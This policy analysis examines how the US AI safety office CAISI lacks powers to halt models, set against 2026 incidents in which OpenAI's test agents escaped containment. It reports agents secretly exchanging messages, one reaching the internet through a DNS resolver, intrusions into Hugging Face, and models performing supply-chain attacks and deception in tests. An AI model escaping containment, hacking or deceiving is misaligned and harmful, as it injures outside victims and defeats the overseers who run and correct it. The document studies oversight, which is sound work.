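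In July, agents got out of the environment within about a day of OpenAI's restart, so the environment needed checking at least as much as the model did. An outside tester might have found the remaining way out, but OpenAI could have declined the help and restarted on the same schedule.

Confirming that a model has stopped misbehaving takes many runs. Suppose it misbehaved in three runs out of ten before the repair. If the repair did nothing, ten clean runs in a row would still happen about 3% of the time (0.7^10), so ten clean runs are fairly good evidence that the repair had some effect. If the model misbehaved in only one run out of a hundred, evaluators would need about 355 clean runs for the same confidence. The calculation also assumes that the runs don't affect one another, which wasn't true of the agents in July. Ruling out rare misbehavior among cooperating agents therefore takes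 a lot of testing, which a company in a hurry to resume work has a reason to skip.

### Telling the people at risk

Briefing other agencies probably requires the least new cooperation, because their evaluators already take part in CAISI's tests. If CAISI had tested a model before the incident, it could share its findings with those agencies on the first day. The unpublished terms of the agreements determine how much of a company's confidential information it could include.

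CISA and the FBI are usually the agencies that then warn the public. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, CISA issued an alert about "agentic offensive frameworks", toolkits attackers use to run AI agents. CISA said the toolkits let attackers hit more organizations faster but don't change their methods or the flaws they look for. The next day, FBI Director Kash Patel promoted the bureau's six-step program for helping organizations withstand such attacks.

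Both warnings concerned attackers who use agents on purpose. A warning about a developer's runaway agents would need different information, such as which services the agents had reached and which credentials they held. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face had that information. CAISI could have helped CISA understand the model's capabilities, but only the companies could have identified who was in danger.

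### Ten million dollars and an acting director

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press story that ABC News ran on November 8, 2026. The METR and Redwood reviewers valued their free use of Sol at about $400,000, which is 4% of CAISI's annual budget. They were mostly reading transcripts, and rerunning the agents would have added to the cost.

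CAISI could afford a review like that occasionally. But Johnson reports that many researchers at the frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. To review more than a few, CAISI would probably need the developers to donate the computing power, as OpenAI did for its reviewers, and they could refuse that too. By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

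The office also lacks a permanent leader. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed that person within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, which would be about July or August, so CAISI may have been losing its director around the time of the intrusion. The head of NIST is now also acting director. Someone has to decide to ask a company for its model, and to keep asking if the company stalls. An acting director who also runs NIST has less time for that.

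The White House may increasingly make such decisions if CAISI's staff report to it informally, as the two former officials described. Critics see this as a threat to CAISI's independence on subjects from cybersecurity to bioweapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in these institutions. Others expect CAISI to have more influence if it is close to the president.

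The second view has some merit. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June when the government asked it to, and it would probably find a request for an internal model harder to refuse from the president's science adviser than from a NIST evaluator. Members of Congress also seem to turn to the White House. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, addressed their call for a coordinated approach to AI safety to the science adviser and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

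But the White House already had this influence and doesn't need CAISI to use it. The extra funding is only a hope, while the critics cite something that has already happened.

### The halt in publication

The administration's June 2026 instruction to stop publishing concerned the capabilities of leading AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal article relayed by Hsiao (2026) in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. CAISI still released its GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17, and the joint report on Kimi K3 followed about six days later. Those seem to be its last public evaluations of particular models. In late November, NIST's page for the office still displayed the GLM-5.2 assessment under "News and Updates". CAISI has also continued to publish guidance, including November's draft on measuring uplift, so the restriction seems to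 apply mainly to results on American models.

Such results were probably scarce even before June. The latest joint test of an American model on the AISI blog, conducted with its US counterpart, covers OpenAI's o1 and dates from December 18, 2024. CAISI may have published other tests on its own.

CAISI has reported on GLM-5.2, but the public has no comparable CAISI report on Sol, which took part in the attack. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop software exploits, and that its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The report came out the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Hugging Face's investigators had just turned to GLM-5.2 after commercial models refused to help. If they had had the report earlier, they would have known from its finding on safeguards which kind of model to try.

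Congress asked about the missing reports in August. In November, the White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the office. It pointed instead to its new Super Intelligence Force and to a risk report that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

There is a case for some secrecy, because a detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards would help criminals, and even a ranking of models by hacking ability could help them choose which one to use. But this is a better reason to leave out the methods than to withhold the results. Companies disclose a lot about their models' abilities themselves. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Criminals would not have learned much more from a CAISI report that reached the same conclusion.

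### What the British institute published

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, and 25 days later Britain's AISI published a kind of test result that CAISI no longer publishes. Before the release, AISI had tested whether Astra would attack targets outside the limits of a hacking test, as other models had done that summer. AISI simulated every action and switched off the filters that normally block such activity, according to its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Supply-chain attacks target software that other organizations build on.

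GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). AISI found that Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

The 29.2% figure comes from scenarios the institute designed to look for this behavior, and customers use the model with the filters on, so it doesn't measure how often Astra attacks someone in ordinary work. The comparison with Sol is more informative. After July, anyone relying on OpenAI's products had reason to ask whether the next model would be more or less inclined to do the same thing, and the comparison shows that Astra was more inclined.

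AISI was also open about its own failure, disclosing the July 28 incident on August 4, a week after detecting it. It had documented 19 actions by Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). On October 1 it described the security changes it had made, and on October 23 it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack.

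CAISI's lack of power to compel companies doesn't explain its silence. AISI can't compel American companies either, yet in August and September it published results that were awkward for OpenAI. It also kept its access. On December 1 it released *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which tested how well three OpenAI models could break into a realistic company network, again with the safeguards disabled. That would have been hard to do without OpenAI's help.

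An American company might reasonably worry more about findings from its own government, since American prosecutors and plaintiffs could use them more easily. But OpenAI's continued work with AISI is decent evidence that publishing results doesn't end voluntary testing. The remaining differences between CAISI and AISI are money and the administration's permission, and only permission explains why CAISI could publish on Chinese models in July.

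### The October 2026 guidance

CAISI's main public response to the summer's escapes was the joint guidance of October 16, 2026, which it wrote with the NSA's AI security center and CISA. It appeared 95 days after Hugging Face cut off the agents and 87 days after OpenAI took responsibility. Johnson calls it the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing the environments where companies test their models. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) says the guidance is especially relevant to models that a company hasn't deployed yet or is running with reduced safeguards. Both were true of the models in the July intrusion.

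NIST, NSA and CISA arranged the ten voluntary practices in five stages. The last column below compares them with what happened at OpenAI.

| Stage | Practices | OpenAI in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Organization and staff readiness | Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors | Staff looked into an alarm on June 27 and let the test continue |
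| Respond | 5. Keeping and analyzing evidence; 6. Shutting down unwanted activity | Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the July 19 alert |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume | Testing resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet within about a day |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public | OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21, but has named no agency that it notified |

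The seventh practice would probably have made the most difference, because a longer pause after July 5 might have prevented the intrusion. The agencies also want senior executives to hear about the risks and then be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. OpenAI's leaders did not have that information about the risks in early July.

The guidance applies to many more events than the state reporting laws do. A control incident doesn't need an outside victim, so the agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal system on July 5 would count as one. An agent that moved money or operated machinery without authorization could also cause a control incident, even if it hacked nothing. The agencies also define near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without causing one. But they left a common severity scale for future work and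 advise each organization to set its own criteria, so a company can write criteria that treat an escape as minor.

Another recommendation is to work with independent auditors. According to Johnson, critics complain that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known groups, such as METR and Redwood, and ask why the companies don't use more established security firms. A government office could do some of this work. In July, AISI reported on its blog early lessons from attacking the systems that frontier companies use to monitor their own models, which is close to the fourth practice. CAISI could offer the same service if it had the staff and the companies agreed.

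The guidance is voluntary, and the people with the most at stake have no say in whether a developer follows it. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that it leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies did give victims some thought, both in the eighth practice and in advising developers to create a channel through which outsiders can report an incident. But a victim has to know which developer to contact, and Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had been in its servers until a week after it stopped the intrusion.

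## Stopping the model: the powers CAISI lacks

CAISI can test a model and brief other agencies about it, but it cannot stop the model from running. It can only ask the developer to halt a test, restrict access or withdraw a product. When OpenAI's staff let a test continue after the alarm of June 27, 2026, CAISI could not have overruled them, even if it had known about the decision.

Mehta (2026) argues in *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that the Hugging Face intrusion exposed deep flaws in the structures that regulate AI. The federal government had very little regulatory structure to begin with, because Congress has not passed a law for stopping a dangerous AI model.

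### Four powers and NIST's statutes

Enforcement power consists of four powers, and an agency may have some without the others. The power to demand records would have let CAISI obtain the agents' logs in July. The power to inspect would have let its staff run the internal model on OpenAI's computers. The power to order a halt would have let it keep OpenAI from restarting its tests on July 7. The power to penalize gives companies a reason to comply with the other three.

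The powers also depend on one another. An agency that can order a halt but can't inspect has to take the company's word that the model has stopped.

NIST has none of these powers over AI developers. Its 1901 founding law puts it in charge of the national standards of measurement and lets it do research and help industry. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directs NIST to support the development of technical standards and best practices for AI. It also required NIST to write a risk management framework, which the law describes as voluntary. CAISI is an office inside NIST, so it starts with no more authority than NIST has.

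NIST does have some of these powers over buildings. After the collapse of the World Trade Center, Congress passed the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, which lets NIST investigate serious building failures. Its teams can enter the site and inspect records, and its director can issue subpoenas, but NIST can't close a building or fine its owner. Another law keeps NIST's reports on such failures out of lawsuits for damages, which gives owners less reason to hide things from investigators. The act covers only buildings, but a similar arrangement for AI would have suited the July 2026 intrusion quite well, since OpenAI had to worry about its legal exposure and held nearly all the evidence.

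### What an executive order can't add

A president can tell agencies how to use the powers they have, but needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to command a private company. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War because neither gave him that authority.

An executive order can, however, redirect a power that Congress has already granted. Biden did this in 2023 when he used the Defense Production Act to order reports from AI developers. The act also lets the president, or an official the president chooses, inspect a company's books and premises when that is necessary to administer the act. So a president could perhaps lend CAISI the first two powers. But Congress wrote the act to secure industrial supplies for national defense, and a developer could argue in court that investigating a runaway model is a different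 purpose. Congress also has to renew most of the act periodically.

Trump's June 2026 order didn't attempt anything like this, and its section on testing rules out mandatory licensing. His September order changed the office's name but not NIST's statutes. Only Congress can give CAISI lasting powers of its own, and several bills would do so.

### A tester that can also compel

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) crash-tests new cars and publishes the ratings, which is fairly close to CAISI's job. It can also demand a manufacturer's records, inspect its factories, order a recall and impose fines. It does this without licensing cars, since manufacturers certify their own models before sale. They carry out most recalls without an order, partly because they know NHTSA could issue one. But NHTSA isn't always fast. On October 2, 2023, a driverless car belonging to the company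 Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to the agency. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash, which took its driverless cars off the road. NHTSA's $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports came almost a year after the crash.

### What influence CAISI has

CAISI can make a private request, publish a finding, refer a case to an agency with legal powers, or advise the government as a customer.

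A company is most likely to comply with a request that costs it little. OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within a business day of hearing from CAISI, but nobody had asked it to withdraw the product. Withdrawing a flagship model would cost far more, and the company would want to know whether the White House supported the request.

CAISI can hardly publish a finding at present, because the administration has told it to stop publishing results on leading models. Publication might not be enough to stop a model anyway. There is no sign that OpenAI withdrew GPT-6 Astra after the British institute's report on its simulated attacks, even though the model had created fake identities to deceive software developers.

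CAISI could refer an incident to an agency that has legal powers, and the nearest one is also in the Commerce Department. Commerce's 90-minute export control order to Anthropic in June is the fastest legal order in the public record. But export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so they are better suited to a released model than to an internal one that American staff are running on American computers.

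A company that expects CAISI to refer its findings to an enforcer will share less next time. Congress anticipated this problem in NIST's cybersecurity work. When companies give NIST information to help it develop voluntary security standards for critical infrastructure, agencies can't use that information to regulate them. It is unknown whether the developer agreements contain a similar protection.

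CAISI could use its arrangement with the General Services Administration to recommend that agencies stop buying a model. That would hurt a company with large federal contracts, but it wouldn't directly affect an internal model, which has no customers.

### OpenAI's own pauses

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice in the summer and autumn of 2026 and set the terms itself each time. The first pause began in late July and lasted two weeks (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). On August 18 the company announced better security and monitoring for its test environments.

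Another agent got out 33 days later, on September 20. It had no permission to use the internet, but it found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numerical ones computers use. It used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed this on September 25 and paused training again.

OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It also planned to attack its own system again to check the repair. On October 23, four weeks after announcing the pause, OpenAI said it had tightened security, barred internet access, and resumed training (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*). No public account describes CAISI having a role in either pause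 or in the decision to resume.

OpenAI deserves credit for stopping, because a month without training its best models is expensive for a company with close competitors. But its first repair was inadequate, and outsiders couldn't have found that out before the next escape. They also couldn't establish how much had gone wrong in September. Transluce, an independent AI research company, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not answered questions about this when Kahn wrote. An agency with the power to demand records could have set a deadline for the answer.

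The White House showed little interest in imposing a pause. That same week, Trump told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, three days after announcing the second pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It was more prone than earlier models to deception and to overstepping its instructions to finish a task.

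Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of the decision but objects that a private company made it. Some of OpenAI's users were already promising to switch to Anthropic, and a competitor in the same position might have released the model. The argument is strong even if OpenAI's motives are good, because a company that behaves well loses customers to one that doesn't, which makes it harder to keep acting on good intentions over time.

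Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", and "seemingly" is a sensible qualifier. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article, reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", without naming them. GPT-6.1 Astra could be one of them, but OpenAI gave a specific reason based on its own tests, and nothing public contradicts it.

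Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also didn't stop work on the underlying base model. OpenAI said it would keep using it to make future versions of GPT-6. The July intrusion came mostly from an internal model, so not selling Astra gave only partial protection against a repeat.

### The NSA's request on cryptography

The clearest case of a government request stopping work at several companies concerns research into breaking encryption. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and that they had promptly reported them to the government.

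Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told both CAISI and the NSA that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics involved in this work, according to VandeHei. So companies sometimes bring CAISI bad news that no law requires them to report. But the NSA made the request to pause the research.

Accounts differ on whether the companies complied. Their joint statement described restricted access to the findings, tighter security and new safeguards against models helping to develop attacks, but didn't mention a pause. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had paused. A Reuters article published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two people familiar with the matter who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. Google's research had nearly stopped in November, and one of the two people said Anthropic's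 had been on hold since October.

The companies probably paused. Reuters' sources gave dates, and the joint statement doesn't deny it. The companies also cited a cryptographer's warning that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries, which suggests they weren't entirely happy with the request.

A request can therefore hold up work at three competing companies for weeks without a public legal order. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds, but called encryption "a little bit of special case". It helped that the NSA is the government's codebreaking agency and that no company wanted the blame for breaking the internet's encryption. CAISI would have neither advantage if it asked a company to withdraw a profitable model.

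The NSA seems to want something firmer. It has shared proposed rules with the companies. These would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. Formal requirements of this kind would be the strictest US limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control advanced encryption programs.

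Critics doubt that even binding rules would work. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. This objection is weaker in an incident, because stopping a model that is attacking someone helps the victim whatever Chinese companies are doing.

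VandeHei compares the NSA's reviews of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and considers the cooperation on encryption smart and proactive. He also says the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models for weaknesses and handle an encryption crisis. He seems right about staff but not about skill, given what CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. The secrecy makes this regime hard to rely on, because a company that receives a request can't easily tell what will happen if it refuses, and the public may never learn of the refusal.

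### Who would decide in a crisis

If a model were attacking other companies' networks today, its developer would be the first to decide whether to stop it. The government would decide next, but it has published no procedure for doing so. Its decision would most likely come from the White House, with advice from the NSA if the danger involved hacking.

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. He had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before. The force's four leaders report directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Open Magazine.

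| Leader | Position | Relevant authority of that office |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, but can't order an AI company to stop |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The FTC can subpoena companies and act against unfair or deceptive practices |
| Emil Michael | Chief technology officer and Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering | Influences the technology that the military develops and buys |
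| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Sets personnel policy for federal staff and has no authority over AI companies |

The task force has no known legal powers of its own. Trump announced it in a post on Truth Social, and a president can't give a task force or CAISI the power to command companies. The task force's leaders can use the powers of the offices they already hold, but of those four offices, only Ferguson's has general authority to investigate companies.

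The force could still have considerable influence in practice, because a company that hears from the Director of National Intelligence knows the request comes from someone who reports to the president. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly played a role in Trump's choice of Clayton to lead the force. If so, an intelligence official would be the natural person to coordinate the response to a hacking incident.

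It's less clear who would call CAISI. Neither of the two White House officials who help manage the office is among the force's leaders. CAISI's evaluators could give evidence to whoever was deciding, and their opinion would matter most for a danger outside the NSA's specialty, such as a model that helps people make pathogens. But officials might still decline to act, particularly if the president thought a halt would help China.

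### The bodies that can compel

Several bodies outside the White House have legal powers to compel companies, but can use them mostly after the first days. Some experts suggested to Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, that the FTC could treat an unauthorized hack by an AI agent as an unfair or deceptive practice, then investigate and fine the developer. Such a case usually takes months. Federal prosecutors can obtain a search warrant within hours, but it lets them collect evidence, not shut down a model. State attorneys general can issue subpoenas, as Alabama's did by late August, about five weeks after OpenAI took responsibility. If a victim sues and asks for an emergency order, a court can order a company to stop within a day or two. This is probably the fastest of these ways to make a company stop, but the victim has to know whom to sue, and Hugging Face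 at first did not.

A criminal case would also be difficult because the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break into Hugging Face. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the reports on OpenAI's agents would read like a confession if they had described employees. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not consider charges under the law as it stands.

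Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer specializing in AI and privacy, thinks this defense gets weaker with each incident. The first company whose agents hacked someone could say it hadn't known they would, but after several cases a developer can't easily claim to be surprised. This seems persuasive as common sense, but a court might still distinguish between knowing that agents sometimes escape and knowing that a particular agent was breaking into a particular company. If OpenAI's leaders had to say in court which of these they knew, the agents' messages and the staff's response to the June 27 alarm would be important evidence, and prosecutors could compel OpenAI to hand over both.

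## The September 2026 accord and the bills for binding powers

On September 29, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill creating a regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department, which also houses CAISI. One Republican objected, which blocked the bill. Later that day, the White House released a voluntary safety accord signed by President Trump and six companies. The accord needed no vote in Congress and does not create any of the powers in Warner's bill.

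### What the six companies signed

The signatories of the White House Accord are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. They aren't quite the companies that work with CAISI. Meta signed the accord but has no known developer agreement, Nvidia mainly makes chips, and Microsoft has a developer agreement but didn't sign the accord. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. It describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

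1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company should also ensure that its models don't hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

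The controls apply during training as well as after release, so they should cover internal models, an improvement on CAISI's agreements as NIST has described them. It's less clear how much the accord adds to companies' existing practices. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six had already adopted several of the practices, and that such guardrails don't always work, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed.

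The board committee may be the most useful layer, because a committee that hears directly from reviewers doesn't need executives to pass warnings on. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. But somebody still has to recognize the problem, and the staff who looked into the June 27 alarm advised that the test didn't need to stop, so they might have had little to tell a director.

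The accord has no government enforcer and no penalty. Trump told reporters it was "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution", though courts can normally enforce a constitution. When a reporter asked why the public should trust tech leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people," according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

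The promise might still have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission could bring a deception case against a company that publicly claimed an outside audit it never commissioned. But such a case wouldn't help anyone on the first day of an intrusion.

News accounts of the accord don't mention a role for CAISI. A company could presumably ask CAISI to be its outside evaluator, if CAISI had the staff. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, work similar to the first of CAISI's six functions.

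The accord leaves room for legislation, stating that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the industry's principles and said Congress would keep deliberating, but didn't commit to a bill.

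### Warner's AI Safety Board

Warner's bill is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). According to Roll Call, an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

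The security controls would probably have mattered most in July 2026. For example, the board could have required developers to limit test agents to an approved list of network connections, or to verify containment before restarting a test. NIST, NSA and CISA recommended both in October, but developers can ignore their guidance.

The access rule would have helped less. OpenAI began its limited release of GPT-5.6 on June 26, so under the rule the board would have had access to the model by May 12, two weeks before agents in OpenAI's research systems first reached the internet without permission. But most of the agents in the attack ran on the internal model, and a deadline based on a release date doesn't apply to a model with no planned release.

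The reporting deadlines are loose. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its models on July 20. If the deadlines run from the day a developer learns of an incident, as they do in the state laws, its report would have been due on July 23 under the 72-hour rule or August 19 under the 30-day rule. OpenAI could have argued for the later date, because Hugging Face had cut off the agents a week before OpenAI made the link, and an attack that has ended is not clearly an imminent threat. OpenAI then would not have had to inform the board until 29 days after it told the public. California's 15-day limit would have required an earlier report if the intrusion had qualified. If the 30-day clock had instead started on July 5, when the agents took over an OpenAI system, the report would have been due on August 4, still three weeks after the attack ended.

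The published terms don't include a power to halt a model that is already running. The board might have achieved something similar by ruling that a company couldn't restart a test without the required controls. But the board would have had to know about the test, and the incident report would have come too late.

Warner's bill didn't have a number yet when he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block by objecting. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, which would normally consider a bill like this first, so Warner can't easily bypass him. The objection doesn't show how many senators support the bill, because nobody else had to take a position.

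Warner's position had hardened over the summer. His Secure A.I. Development Act would create only a voluntary system for reporting incidents, according to a July 21 summary from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026), released the day OpenAI took responsibility for the intrusion. The bill was closer to CAISI's work in other respects, as it would put a risk board inside NIST to develop technical evaluations. It would also give the NSA access to models 21 days before release. The bill's text, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), counts a model as frontier if someone could modify it to perform well at seriously dangerous tasks. This definition is sensible, since OpenAI was running GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards in July.

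A developer that failed to comply with the July bill would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The minimum comes to $36.5 million a year, which a large developer could afford. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* points out that a company could release the model before the NSA finished its tests, and that the bill has no process for settling disputes over the results.

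### Bills that could stop a model

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has an "AI Kill Switch" bill in the Senate. A House bill with a similar name is better documented. Lawmakers from both parties introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of causing "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that the government could also restrict a model without shutting it down.

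The condition concerns what a system could do, so officials could act before a disaster. But Homeland Security would need someone to tell it what a model can do, and CAISI and the NSA are the obvious candidates. In July, OpenAI began stopping its test runs before the government is known to have heard of its role, and it had shut down the internal model by July 31. A shutdown order would have been useful mainly between those dates, to keep the company from restarting the model before outsiders had examined it.

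The FRONTIER Act is more detailed. The July 22 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as sponsor. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The power would cover development and internal use as well as deployment, so it would have applied to OpenAI's internal model.

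The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent. The provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it. CAISI is already part of Commerce, so its evaluators could supply the technical evidence for both orders.

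*Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, says the FRONTIER Act would also give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days in an earlier draft. The bill defines such an incident by four triggers, three of which don't require harm. This would give the government much earlier warnings than the state laws do. But according to the analysis, the government could still act only on large events. The July 2026 intrusion might well have led to a report but no order, because one company's stolen data and rebuilt servers fall far short of a catastrophe.

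### Bills to put CAISI in statute

The Commerce Department set up CAISI on its own authority, so a future secretary could presumably close it as easily as Lutnick renamed it. At least three proposals from 2026 would give it a basis in law.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would make CAISI permanent and have it lead the development of standards. It would override state AI regulation for three years, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) places CAISI in the first subtitle of its opening title, which covers frontier AI governance.

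In the Senate, S. 3952 would create the center within NIST, along with an AI testbed program shared by several agencies. Most of the activities would remain voluntary, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would also extend through 2035 NIST's authority to hire critical technical experts, which may be its most useful provision for an incident because CAISI can't examine many models with its present staff.

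A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce study whether to make the center a separate agency within the department, and recommend any additional authority to Congress. The study would be optional, so a secretary who didn't want a stronger CAISI could decline to do it.

A statute would give CAISI some protection from being closed or ignored, but these proposals wouldn't let it demand anything from a developer. The AI Incident Reporting Act from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would complement them and be more useful for incidents. It would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce, according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. The Secretary could then pass a report to CAISI without involving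 another department.

### What Congress has done since

In early September, a different Senate bill had seemed more likely to pass. Cruz was writing it with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who described the bill as the only viable option before 2027. The negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and the government the power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

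By September 29 the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November 3 midterm elections, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said that day he was still working on it. Warner promised to keep pushing his own bill but expected Congress to be away until after the elections. In October the top Democrat on Cruz's committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

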